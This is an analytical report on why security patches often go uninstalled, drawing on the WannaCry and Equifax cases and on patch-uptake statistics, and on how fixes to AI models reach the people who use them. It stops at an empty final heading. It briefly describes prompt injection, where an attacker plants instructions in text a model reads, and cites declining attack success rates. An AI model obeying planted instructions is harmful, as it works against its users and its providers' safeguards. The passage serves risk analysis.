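# Patch uptake gaps in software security and their analogue for AI models

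## What a fix is and how it reaches users

A patch is a change that a software maker issues after release to remove a known fault from a program. It does nothing for a computer until someone installs it, and on many computers nobody does so for months, or ever. In 2017, the WannaCry worm and the data breach at the credit bureau Equifax both exploited vulnerabilities for which patches already existed. Developers of AI models face a related problem, because they also find faults after release and change their models in response, and those changes have to reach whoever runs or uses the model.

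A fix is any change made after release and meant to stop a known fault in a program or model from doing harm. A patch is one kind of fix, and a filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach a model is another, even though the fault stays in the model.

### The life of a software vulnerability

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use. CERT/CC, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, divides the process of handling a vulnerability into phases. Someone discovers the fault, often an outside researcher, and reports it to the software's maker or to a coordinator. An analyst checks the report and ranks it against the others waiting. Programmers develop and test a remedy, ideally a patch. The maker then tells the public about the vulnerability and the remedy. The last phase is deploying the remedy to the affected systems.

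Attackers read the same announcements of a patch as users. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, observes that risk usually rises once a vulnerability is public, because attackers are then more likely to develop working attacks on it. A user who ignores a patch can therefore end up worse off than when the fault was secret. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists vulnerabilities known to have been attacked in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. *Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues, 2020), a review of 72 studies, reports that most attacks outside the laboratory exploited a known vulnerability that already had a patch.

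An organisation that uses the software starts its work at about the point where the maker finishes. Dissanayake and colleagues divide this work into five phases. Staff learn of the patch and obtain it. They scan their systems to see which ones it applies to and decide what to do first. They test the patch, make backups and deal with any other software the patch depends on. They then install it. Afterwards, they check that it installed properly and broke nothing else.

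Even after installation, some patches take effect only after a restart or a change of settings, so, as Souppaya and Scarfone point out, verification has to confirm both that the patch is present and that it is working. They also recommend continued monitoring, because a user or an attacker may uninstall the patch, someone may restore an old version from a backup, or a device may be reset to its vulnerable factory state.

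Two measures describe how far this process has got:

- Uptake, written U(t), is the share of affected copies or users that a fix has reached at time t. If 600 of 1,000 affected machines have a working patch 30 days after its release, then U(30) = 0.6. Because patches can come off again, U(t) can fall as well as rise.
- The exposure window is the time between a fix becoming available and a given user being protected by it. In the same example, 400 machines have windows that are still open after 30 days. The time before the fix existed does not count, though the machines were vulnerable then as well.

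### Fixes that users install and fixes that the maker applies

All of this assumes that the user has a copy of the program. With software as a service, the vendor runs the program on its own servers and patches it there, and users reach it over the internet. Souppaya and Scarfone list moving to such a service as one way an organisation can transfer risk to someone else. *Patching the Cloud*, a 2015 research note on when vendors choose to release software, starts from the observation that vendors bear a larger share of the costs of defects when they run the software than when they sell copies.

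If the vendor runs a single version for all its customers, replacing it closes every exposure window at about the same time, and no customer has to read a notice or schedule a restart. In some intermediate arrangements, the vendor automatically sends patches to machines it does not run, but some of those patches still need the user's cooperation before they install.

Commercial AI models only partly resemble software as a service, because providers commonly run several versions at once and some developers give copies away. Much of the confidence that models can be corrected later comes from this resemblance.

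### How people get access to AI models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the provider or a cloud partner controls, and people reach the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Providers may offer snapshots, which are dated, fixed versions of a hosted model, each with its own name. They may also offer an alias, a more general name that they can redirect to a newer snapshot without any action by the customer. A company that has built a product around a model often prefers to request one named snapshot, which developers call pinning, so that the model behind the product does not change. Providers eventually withdraw snapshots. Deprecation is the announcement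 that a hosted model will be withdrawn, and retirement is the date it stops responding to requests.

Customers can also change models themselves. Fine-tuning means training an existing model, the base, on additional data, usually to suit it to a particular task. The result is called a fine-tuned derivative. Some providers sell fine-tuning through their APIs and keep the weights. Anyone may download, copy and run the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places these arrangements on a scale, from models that outsiders cannot access, through apps, APIs and fine-tuning services, to downloadable weights and finally weights released with code and training data. The more open the release, the less control the developer has over which version people run, and it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

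### Four forms of fix for an AI model

A developer who learns of a fault in a released model can respond in four ways. They differ in what changes and, more importantly for this report, in who has to act.

1. The provider changes a server-side safeguard. This is a filter, instruction or routing rule that sits outside the weights, such as a classifier that screens requests on the way in or answers on the way out. Only the provider has to act, and the change applies to all the traffic that the safeguard covers.
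2. The provider puts new weights behind an existing alias. Again only the provider acts, and customers who use the alias get the new model with their next request. Customers who have pinned the old snapshot do not.
3. The provider releases new weights under a new name. Each customer now has to change the name in its own software, and a careful one will test the new model first.
4. The developer offers new weights for download. Everyone who runs a copy has to hear of the new version, fetch it and put it in place of the old one. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old version has to redo that training on the new one, or find some other remedy.

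Bengio and colleagues write that hosts of closed models can roll out a fix universally, while developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. However, although the host of a closed model can put every request through a new filter, customers who have pinned an old snapshot still use the old weights for as long as the host keeps that snapshot in service.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fix for AI models that is closer to an ordinary patch. The vendor sends customers a short learned prefix, which the customer's system attaches to the front of every input while the weights stay the same. For Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the prefix adds 0.003 per cent to the number of parameters, so it is very easy to distribute. But the customer still has to apply it, so in terms of uptake it resembles new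 weights offered for download.

### What retraining does to a fault

A software patch usually removes an identified defect. Suppose a program fails to check the length of an incoming message, and an overlong message lets an attacker take control. Once a programmer adds the check, that attack fails every time, and anyone can rerun it to confirm this. Souppaya and Scarfone treat patches and upgrades as the only responses that can completely eliminate a vulnerability without removing functions from the software.

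A language model has no such line to correct. Its weights jointly determine a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and retraining shifts those probabilities. The prefix that Arif and colleagues propose shows the mechanism plainly, because its stated aim is to bring one set of probabilities closer to another. They start from a faulty model M and a safer reference model M′, and ideally they would choose the prefix P that solves

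$$P^* = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{M'}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{M}(\cdot \mid [P;x])\big)\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, π stands for a model's probabilities for what comes next, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula selects the prefix that brings the faulty model's probabilities closest to the safer model's, on average over a collection of prompts. Developers often cannot see those probabilities, so Arif and colleagues first train the prefix so that the faulty model imitates the safer model's answers, and then so that it favors those answers over its own.

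A good average over a collection of prompts does not guarantee a good result on any single prompt, especially one that an attacker has worded to be unlike the rest. The toxicity tests also measure the degree of a problem, not whether it is gone. The researchers drew 25 answers to each of a set of prompts kept out of training, then scored how toxic the worst answers were and how often toxic ones appeared. In their experiments on Llama-3-8B, the prefix substantially lowered the average worst score, which is a real improvement but does not show that the vulnerability was eliminated.

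The record on deliberate attacks supports the same conclusion. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. Bengio and colleagues reproduce developers' figures on the success rate of these attacks against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rate fell over that period but remained relatively high. Those models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of the current rate, but they illustrate how such a fault shrinks in stages.

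Some software patches fix only part of the problem, and Souppaya and Scarfone warn that installing one can create a new security problem while repairing the old one. Still, a software maker can often show that a particular hole is gone, while a model developer can usually show only that the fault has become rarer in the tests it ran. Even 100 per cent uptake may therefore leave some of the fault in place.

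### The assumption that faults are cheap to correct later

Nobody finds every fault before release. The decision to release anyway is easier to defend if the developer can put things right afterwards at low cost. That assumption contains three separate claims:

a. A fix is cheap to make.

b. A fix is cheap to deliver.

c. A fix reaches everyone.

Each claim can be false even if the others are true. A new filter may take little work, but Arif and colleagues say the usual ways of making a model itself safer require a lot of computation, data preparation and retraining.

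*Sell First, Fix Later*, a 2006 research note in *Management Science*, models a software firm whose marginal cost of repairing each copy, like that of producing it, is effectively zero. Developing a patch has a fixed cost, so the cost per copy falls as the market grows, and the firm has an incentive to release a buggier product early and patch it later. Users, however, still need staff time to test patches and face interruptions to their work, which is a large part of why they delay installing them.

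Saying that a fix reaches everyone means that U(t) reaches 1 soon enough to matter. Even a fix that is easy to produce and download may not achieve this. The harm from a shortfall also depends on how much damage each unprotected copy can do.

OpenAI has made the most explicit case for releasing AI systems and correcting them in use, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it now sees progress as a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, society gets time to adapt, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If powerful AI instead arrived in one jump, developers could only practise for that moment and treat present systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld its model GPT-2.

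OpenAI also appeals to experience in *language model safety and misuse*, an earlier post about the two years after it opened its API in June 2020. The company reported that real use had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. Misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and existing ways of evaluating language models had limitations. This argument is serious because a developer cannot build a safeguard against a kind of misuse it has not thought of, and holding a model back for longer would not necessarily have revealed those kinds.

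OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued more bluntly in October 2026 that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). UNIAN's Ukrainian-language account of the interview, *Глава OpenAI розповів, чим світу доведеться пожертвувати заради переваг ШІ*, adds that he called catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI, "unacceptable". His argument does not mention fixes, but it is much easier to accept if each hack leads to a repair that protects people from the next one.

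The case for iterative deployment depends only partly on uptake. What a developer learns from a fault in today's model can improve the next model even if every customer stays on the old one. But people exposed to the old model don't benefit until a fix reaches them, and when the fault is dangerous, protecting them matters most. OpenAI says that some future models may carry unacceptable risks even relative to their benefits, and that it might restrict such models to trusted users or constrained environments. It also says that any decision to share a model's weights widely should consider how a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning.

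## WannaCry and Equifax: patches that existed and were not installed

Two attacks that began a day apart in May 2017 exploited vulnerabilities that had been disclosed, with patches, about two months earlier. On 12 May, the WannaCry worm spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across England. On 13 May, intruders entered the network of Equifax, one of the three major US companies that compile people's credit histories. Official investigators later reconstructed both events in enough detail to trace each patch from its release to the step where installation stalled.

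| | English health service | Equifax |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | 14 March 2017 | 7 March 2017 |
| Warnings to those affected | 17 March and 28 April | 8 March, then internally on 9 March |
| Step that failed | Installation by local organisations | Finding the server that needed the patch |
| Attack | 12 May | 13 May |
| Days from disclosure to attack | 59 | 67 |

### WannaCry in the English health service

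WannaCry was ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. It could spread automatically between computers by exploiting a fault in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation. Microsoft had published a patch for supported versions of Windows on 14 March, in security bulletin MS17-010.

NHS Digital advised the National Health Service (NHS) in England on computer security. It emailed alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking NHS trusts to apply the patch, according to *Investigation* (2018), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor. England had 236 trusts, the local organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services, and each was responsible for the security of its own computers.

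Many trusts did not install the patch, and no national body knew which ones, because the Department of Health and its agencies had no formal way of checking whether trusts had followed an alert. They set one up on 12 May, with the attack already under way, and asked every organisation to report by midnight. Before then, NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts on a voluntary basis. None had passed, but NHS Digital had no power to make them fix the problems it found.

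WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts. It infected 34 of them, locking staff out of their devices. The other 46 were disrupted without being infected, for example because they had shut down their email as a precaution or shared systems with an infected trust. (The first edition of the National Audit Office's report, still summarised on its website, gave 81 trusts disrupted and 37 infected.) WannaCry also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 general practices. NHS England, which led the response, identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the full number was over 19,000. At least 139 patients lost an appointment after an urgent referral for possible cancer, and five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients. According to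 *Special Report*, the journalist Winder's account of the health service's own *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), the attack directly affected only 1 per cent of NHS activity.

WannaCry could have done more damage. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in it that stopped it from locking devices, including those that nobody had patched.

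Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. More than 90 per cent of all NHS devices used it. About 5 per cent of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing patches. By 12 May, the exposure windows of the unpatched Windows 7 machines had been open for 59 days, but those of the XP machines had not yet opened because Microsoft released an XP patch for this fault only after the attack.

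The National Audit Office also gives a rare figure for uptake. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 3,486 GP practices, or 44 per cent, had applied the necessary patches, so U(61) was 0.44. This was two days after a worldwide attack, and NHS England was working with the practices' IT suppliers that weekend to patch their systems.

### Equifax and the Apache Struts patch

Apache Struts is free software for building web applications. On 7 March 2017, its makers disclosed a vulnerability that received a severity score of 10, the highest possible. The next day, the US government's computer emergency team issued a public alert naming the versions that users should install. Instructions for exploiting the vulnerability were already online, and someone with basic computer skills could follow them, according to *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*, a Senate Permanent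 Subcommittee on Investigations staff report based on interviews and more than 45,000 pages of documents.

Equifax's policy required staff to install critical patches within 48 hours. On 9 March, its vulnerability team forwarded the government's alert to more than 400 employees and repeated the deadline. But the distribution list did not include the developer who knew that Equifax used Struts in its online dispute portal, where people could challenge errors in their credit reports. A senior manager above that developer received the alert and did not pass it on. Equifax also left developers to sign up individually for security notices from software makers, and this developer had not signed up for Apache's.

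Only one of the 400 recipients replied. An employee in Spain had found two versions of Struts in his office and wanted to confirm that neither was on the list. A colleague confirmed this, but added that Apache no longer supported either version and that both had other unfixed vulnerabilities that were several years old.

The company had another chance to find the portal when its security team scanned the network for vulnerable copies of Struts. The scan missed the subdirectory that held the portal's copy and found nothing. Under Equifax's procedures, a clean scan meant either that someone had installed the patch or that there had been nothing to patch. Equifax's former chief security officer told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that she had assumed the IT department had patched Struts, because the scans never showed a problem.

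On 14 March, Equifax installed rules to detect and block attacks on Struts, and it blocked a significant number of attempts that day. The rules did not remove the vulnerability, and they missed attacks hidden in encrypted traffic to the portal. Equifax needed a valid security certificate for the portal to inspect that traffic, and the certificate had expired.

The intruders got in through the portal on 13 May. They found usernames and passwords that employees had saved without encryption, and used them to reach other databases. On 29 July, Equifax staff replaced the expired certificate and almost immediately saw suspicious traffic to an internet address in China. They took the portal offline the next day. Equifax applied the patch in August, nearly five months after the alert.

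Accounts differ slightly on how long the intruders went undetected. The Belfer Center's *Equifax Data Breach* (2021), a summary from a Harvard research centre, gives 76 days. The Senate staff give 78, which matches the interval from the first intrusion to the closing of the portal. Estimates of the number of victims, who could not have installed the patch themselves, grew as the investigation went on. Equifax announced 143 million in September 2017, and the House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018) puts the final figure at 148 million, or 56 per cent of American adults.

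### Why available patches stay uninstalled

Equifax could not meet its own deadline because it did not have a complete list of the software it ran. Internal auditors had reported the lack of an inventory in October 2015. They also found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities that staff had not patched, most of them over 90 days old. Management planned to finish the inventory by June 2017 but had not done so when Equifax discovered the breach.

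Equifax's two main competitors, TransUnion and Experian, did have inventories. TransUnion began patching Struts within days. Experian hired a security firm to look for the vulnerability, found it on a server, took the server offline and started to patch it. TransUnion's written deadlines were looser than Equifax's 48-hour rule, allowing a week for emergency patches to outside software and a month for critical ones. But Equifax's rule could only work for software the company knew it had.

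The health service had a similar problem at national level. The Department of Health and its agencies held little information about the equipment in each trust, so police investigating the attack had to collect details of devices site by site. Individual trusts may have known more about their own computers, so the parallel with Equifax is not exact.

A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. At Equifax, the warning did not reach the developer. In the NHS, some trusts received it but could not patch equipment such as MRI scanners, which had Windows XP built in and whose updates the supplier controlled. NHS England and NHS Digital said these suppliers often provided poor support. According to the National Audit Office, NHS Digital's review of the attack found that the organisations that mostly followed its advice already had fairly mature security, while the vulnerable trusts were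 not taking action. More alerts would probably have done little for the trusts that most needed to patch.

Even people who receive the right warning have other work to do and many other warnings to read. The US government's vulnerability database rated 2,165 vulnerabilities as critical in 2017, nearly six a day. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the Equifax breach, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that choosing among them was a key challenge: "If everything is critical then nothing is critical." Installing the patch could also be laborious. A government official said Struts was difficult to patch because so much of the process is manual, though Mandiant considered patching easy on a standard installation.

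Old systems make patching harder. According to an Equifax document from August 2017, the company could not adequately fix its patching problems unless it moved old applications to newer system software, and doing so would create "significant operational risk". Some NHS applications depended on Windows XP, so trusts could not always remove it. Merged trusts told auditors that they found it challenging to combine their IT systems and to run many versions of Windows at once. This may help explain why 23 of the 34 infected trusts employed more than the median number of staff.

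People also misjudged what was at stake. NHS trusts had generally not identified computer security as a risk to patients and tended to overestimate how ready they were for an attack. NHS Digital attributed this to a lack of understanding, not neglect. At Equifax, the chief information officer ran the department that installed patches, yet he described patching to Senate staff as a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down" from him. He said nobody had ever told him about the Struts vulnerability.

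These problems might not have been disastrous if someone had checked that the patches were installed. Equifax's auditors wrote in 2015 that the company relied on an "honor system" in which the IT team reported that it had installed a patch and the security team then ran a scan. By 2017 Equifax had a system for tracking vulnerabilities, but it did not alert managers when one went unfixed for too long. The Struts vulnerability came up at monthly security meetings in March and April but apparently was no longer on the agenda after that, because unresolved items did not carry over from one month's slides to the next. The NHS had no national check until the day of the attack.

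Someone also needs the authority to make organizations install patches. NHS Digital, which understood the problem best, could only advise. NHS Improvement and the Care Quality Commission could order trusts to improve their performance, but neither was mainly concerned with computers. Equifax, as a single company, could have given its own staff orders. Its security team set the rules and its IT department had to follow them. Many of its security policies mentioned consequences for non-compliance, but the Senate staff found no case in which the company had acted against an employee who failed to comply. *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the House committee's summary of its findings, attributes the gap between making IT policy and carrying it out to unclear lines of authority.

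Outside pressure on Equifax was also weak. *What the Next Congress Should Do to Prevent a Recurrence* (House Oversight and Science Committee Democrats, 2018) argues that financial regulators had the power to examine Equifax's security but did not fully use it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could fine a company only for breaking an earlier settlement with the agency, so it could not fine one for a first failure to protect people's data. Equifax later agreed to a settlement of up to $425 million, but this came too late to make it install the patch before the breach.

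### How much the missing patches explain

Missing patches only partly explain the two disasters. The National Audit Office found that trusts could have kept WannaCry out by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly, whether or not they had patched. Firewalls filter traffic between a network and the outside world. Every infected organisation therefore lacked two protections, either of which would have been enough. Having an alternative to patching matters most for devices that could not be patched, such as the scanners running Windows XP. Trusts could have isolated these from the rest of the network, though staff might then have had to move information by hand.

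The patch would have closed the entrance that the intruders used at Equifax, but what they could do once inside depended on other weaknesses. The company had chosen not to divide its network into separate zones because an open network made its business run more efficiently, so the intruders could move from a complaints website to databases that had little to do with it. Equifax also lacked basic tools to detect changes to files on the portal. With a valid certificate, it might have noticed the intrusion in May. The Senate staff say the certificate had expired eight months before Equifax replaced it, while the House committee says 19 months. Either way, it expired well before anyone disclosed the Struts vulnerability. The House committee also counted more than 300 expired certificates across the company, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

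The House committee called the Equifax breach "entirely preventable", and the head of the National Audit Office, Amyas Morse, said that basic security practice could have prevented the WannaCry attack on the NHS. Both judgements are reasonable, but they come from people who knew which vulnerability the attackers had used, whereas staff at Equifax and in the NHS trusts had to pick it out from a long list.

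It is also risky to draw general lessons from these two cases, since people studied them because they ended badly. Many NHS organisations had the same weaknesses and escaped infection. Even if all 34 infected trusts were among the 88 that had failed an inspection, another 54 had failed one and were not locked out of their devices. If the GP practices that had not applied the patches by 14 May were all vulnerable two days earlier, WannaCry infected only about one in seven of them. Timing seems to have mattered a good deal. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions. NHS England believes this was because WannaCry reached them early in the day, before the researcher activated the kill switch, and does not think security was worse there. The auditors also found no clear relationship between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership, although the inspectors who had rated that leadership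 had not been looking at computer security.

Something similar may be true of Equifax. The former head of its vulnerability team told Senate staff that the company was "typically pretty good" at patching within 48 hours after urgent alerts like the one about Struts. He and a colleague also said that security staff at other companies had told them the same thing could have happened there. Both were defending their own work, and the 2015 audit gives reason to doubt the claim about patching within 48 hours. Still, congressional committees don't investigate alerts that a company handles well, or patching delays that no attacker exploits.

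TransUnion and Experian are the closest comparisons to Equifax. They are in the same industry and received the same public warning, and neither was breached through Struts. However, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no indication that anyone had tried to attack them through it, so their defences may not have been tested. Like Equifax, they lacked written policies for tracking their certificates. Their response does show that a credit bureau could find its vulnerable copies of Struts soon after the alert. This is strong evidence against the view of Equifax's former chief information officer, who told the Senate staff that he did not think the company could have done anything differently. Judging whether Equifax was unusually slow compared with companies in general would require data on how long organisations that were not attacked take to install patches.

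## How quickly software patches are installed

Researchers measure uptake by taking a set of computers that all have a known vulnerability, testing each one daily or weekly, and recording when it stops being vulnerable. Most of these computers belong to organisations that never had a well-known breach.

### Survival curves

Researchers usually present such results as a survival curve, S(t), which gives the share of machines still vulnerable after t days. If nobody removes a patch, S(t) = 1 − U(t).

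Some machines drop out of a study before anyone patches them, because their owners switch them off or move them to another address. Counting them as unpatched can make uptake look too low, and leaving them out altogether can make it look too high. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, apply to vulnerabilities, uses each machine for as long as researchers can observe it:

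$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{i:\, t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here d_i is the number of machines patched at time t_i, and n_i is the number still vulnerable and under observation just before then. Suppose researchers follow 100 vulnerable servers. Owners patch 20 in the first week, so the estimated share still unpatched is 0.8. Ten other servers then go offline. In the second week, owners patch 14 of the remaining 70, or one fifth, so the estimate falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

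Published figures also differ in their starting point. Many measure from the day an organisation's scanner detected the vulnerability, or from the day CISA added it to the KEV catalogue, rather than from the patch's release. Either date can fall well after the release, so two sources can give very different numbers of days for similar behaviour.

### A simple model of uptake

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe the installation of patches with a single exponential curve:

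$$U(t) = 1 - e^{-\beta t}$$

The constant β is the rate at which owners patch the machines that are still vulnerable. Lohn and Jackson, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, use a baseline of β = 1/144 per day, so about 0.7 per cent of the remaining machines get the patch each day. At that rate, half the machines have the patch after about 100 days (144 × ln 2), and the number still vulnerable halves again every 100 days.

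Lohn and Jackson took this half-life from *The Attack of the Clones*, a 2015 study by Nappa and colleagues of programs that run on users' own computers. As Przymus and colleagues summarise it, the study covered 10 popular applications, 1,593 vulnerabilities and 8.4 million computers over five years. For about half of the vulnerabilities, patch uptake reached 50 per cent within about 100 days, so the baseline represents a vulnerability in the middle of a wide range. Lohn and Jackson think installation alone may be somewhat faster, because the study's timelines also included the time makers spent developing patches.

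WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its patch. The formula gives

$$U(59) = 1 - e^{-59/144} \approx 0.34$$

At this rate, about 34 per cent of machines would have had the patch by then. The 44 per cent uptake among GP practices on day 61 is higher than the 35 per cent the formula gives, but it followed a weekend of emergency work, and it is a share of practices, not computers.

The formula estimates that 37 per cent of machines would have been patched by day 67, when the intruders entered Equifax. Equifax patched Struts at least 147 days after disclosure, by which time at most 36 per cent of machines would still have been unpatched. By this standard Equifax was slower than most, but many others would have been as slow. This comparison is only a weak defence of Equifax, because the baseline mixes minor faults with serious ones and comes from programs on people's own computers,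 not from servers open to the internet.

### Machines that nobody patches

With a single exponential, a machine that has gone a year without a patch is as likely to get one tomorrow as a machine on the first day. This is unrealistic because careful administrators patch early, so the machines still vulnerable are increasingly those whose owners don't know about the fault, can't install the patch or have forgotten the machine exists. The formula leaves 8 per cent of machines unpatched after one year and less than 1 per cent after two, but Lohn and Jackson themselves note that some systems may never be able to take a patch.

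On 30 July 2002, the developers of OpenSSL, free software that encrypts web traffic, announced a fault that let an attacker take over a web server. In an early study of patching, *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) followed 891 affected sites from that day. He found them by searching Google for secure web pages containing random dictionary words. A patched server could still report its old version number, so he tested for the fault directly, twice a day, by sending a message one byte too long. Patched servers rejected the message, and unpatched ones accepted it without harm.

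Rescorla expected these administrators to be better than average, because they had chosen to run security software and mostly used Unix systems. Yet a week after the announcement they had fixed only 23 per cent of the servers, and after two weeks less than a third. He fitted the following curve to the percentage still vulnerable over the first four weeks:

$$V(t) = 36e^{-0.11t} + 60$$

The curve falls quickly towards 60 per cent, with the excess halving about every six days, but it never drops below that level. Rescorla concluded that roughly 35 per cent of administrators watched for security updates and acted on them at once, while the rest did nothing.

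| Days since the fix | Still vulnerable, baseline with β = 1/144 | Still vulnerable, Rescorla's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 77% |
| 14 | 91% | 68% |
| 28 | 82% | 62% |
| 45 | 73% | 60% |
| 365 | 8% | 60% |

The baseline overestimates the share of servers left unpatched in the first weeks of this case and greatly underestimates it over the first year. The last figure in Rescorla's column is an extrapolation that stopped applying on 13 September, 45 days after the announcement, when a worm called Slapper began to spread through the same fault. Many administrators who had ignored the announcement then patched their servers, and the new curve Rescorla fitted to this second wave had a floor of about 33 per cent. He suspected that many of them had been waiting, deliberately or not, for a working attack to appear before patching. Waiting can be reasonable because patches can have faults of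 their own, but an administrator who waits for a worm risks having a server infected before it is patched.

Administrators were more likely to patch servers that had been kept up to date. By day 28, they had fixed about 70 per cent of the servers that had been running the latest OpenSSL release, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of those on slightly older releases in the same series. They had fixed none of the servers running versions older than 0.9.4. A server that has missed several updates is more likely to miss the next one, because it needs more work to bring up to date and its owner probably pays less attention to it.

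Administrators could also have closed the hole by changing one setting to turn off an obsolete version of the encryption protocol, which almost no visitors still needed. This was easier than patching, but only five servers consistently appeared to have been fixed this way. More than 90 per cent of the advisories from operating system makers did not mention that only servers with the old protocol turned on were vulnerable, and Rescorla thought most administrators did not know that turning it off was an option.

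The first patch also added checks that an attacker could trigger to crash the server, so the developers released a corrected version in August. At the end of the study, 19 per cent of the servers ran the corrected version and 14 per cent still ran the flawed one. People who had installed the first patch generally did not install the second, which was announced less prominently and repaired a less serious fault. A maker who has to correct a patch therefore cannot count on as many people installing the correction as installed the original.

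### Known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025

These measurements are old, and organisations have since bought better scanners and patching tools. The best current evidence is in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which the US telecommunications company Verizon compiled from almost a hundred contributors. The report is annual, and the latest edition covers incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025.

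Organisations fully remediated only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, even though these are the vulnerabilities they have most reason to fix quickly. The median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. The remediation figures come from more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

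The 43-day median presumably covers only the vulnerabilities that organisations finished fixing. If they left 74 per cent at least partly open, the median over all of them would be longer than any time observed. The 26 per cent that were fully fixed is a better measure of how many fixes are slow or never finished.

Exploiting a vulnerability was also the first step in 31 per cent of breaches with a known starting point, excluding those caused by mistakes or insiders. That was up from 20 per cent a year earlier, and exploitation overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Not all of these breaches are failures of patching, because attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability before a patch exists. But attackers also continue to exploit old vulnerabilities. CyberScoop reports that the KEV catalogue held more than 1,500 vulnerabilities in February 2026, and that attackers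 had exploited 65 per cent of them in the previous year.

Verizon's survival curve for these vulnerabilities uses data from Qualys, a company that sells vulnerability scanning and patching tools. Abbasi, writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, puts the contribution at more than a billion anonymised records over four annual reports. The same vulnerability on 500 computers counts as 500 instances. Of the instances in the 2025 data, 35 per cent were still open 28 days after CISA listed the vulnerability, compared with 27 per cent in 2024. The curve then flattened at 9 per cent, or roughly 47 million instances that nobody seemed likely to close soon.

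A single exponential does not fit these data either. A curve that passes through 35 per cent on day 28 has a half-life of about 18 days and drops below 1 per cent after about four months, whereas the data have a lasting remainder of 9 per cent. Organisations still closed these instances much faster than in the Lohn and Jackson baseline, which leaves 82 per cent open on day 28. This is partly because Qualys counts from the KEV listing, when some patches had already been available for a while. Organisations probably also patch faster when they know attackers are using a fault.

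Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detection to closure, unchanged from earlier years. Qualys times each instance separately, while Verizon's 43 days measures the full resolution of a vulnerability. An organisation might patch half of its affected laptops in nine days but take until day 43 to reach the last server in a branch office, and an attacker could get in through that server alone.

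Both companies attribute the worse figures in 2025 mainly to volume. The median organisation had 16 KEV vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11. In the Qualys data, the number of KEV instances rose by 78 per cent in one year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Organisations closed more instances than ever, and they patched 63.7 million before CISA had listed the vulnerability. That was 30 per cent more than in the previous year, but the share of all instances patched this early fell from 16.6 to 12.1 per cent. Empirical Security, another of Verizon's research partners, reports in *The DBIR Confirms the New Bottleneck in Security* that organisations at their best fix only 30 to 40 per cent of KEV instances in the first week after detection.

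Qualys's figures presumably describe its customers, about 10,000 organisations according to VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder*. Organisations that pay for a scanning service are likely to patch faster than those that don't know what software they run, and the figures probably leave out home users and most very small firms. The unpatched share across all computers could therefore be higher than 9 per cent.

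Qualys also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Abbasi argues that more investment in staff, tools or process cannot close the gap and that organisations need automated patching, which Qualys sells. He cites Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching by people, a limit set by the time needed for human review and approval. The data offer only limited support for this. He reports that organisations got faster in 2023 and again in 2024, then slowed in 2025 under a much larger load. That pattern fits a shortage of capacity in 2025 at least as well as a permanent limit.

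The difficulty of handling so many vulnerabilities may partly lie in choosing which to patch first. According to VPN Central, Qualys found that only 357 of the 48,172 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 were both remotely exploitable and actively used by attackers. An organisation that could identify those 357 on the day they were disclosed would have a manageable list. Nobody can do that reliably, though Abbasi says a minority of organisations consistently do better than most by patching the likeliest targets before CISA lists them.

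### Patches that someone else installs

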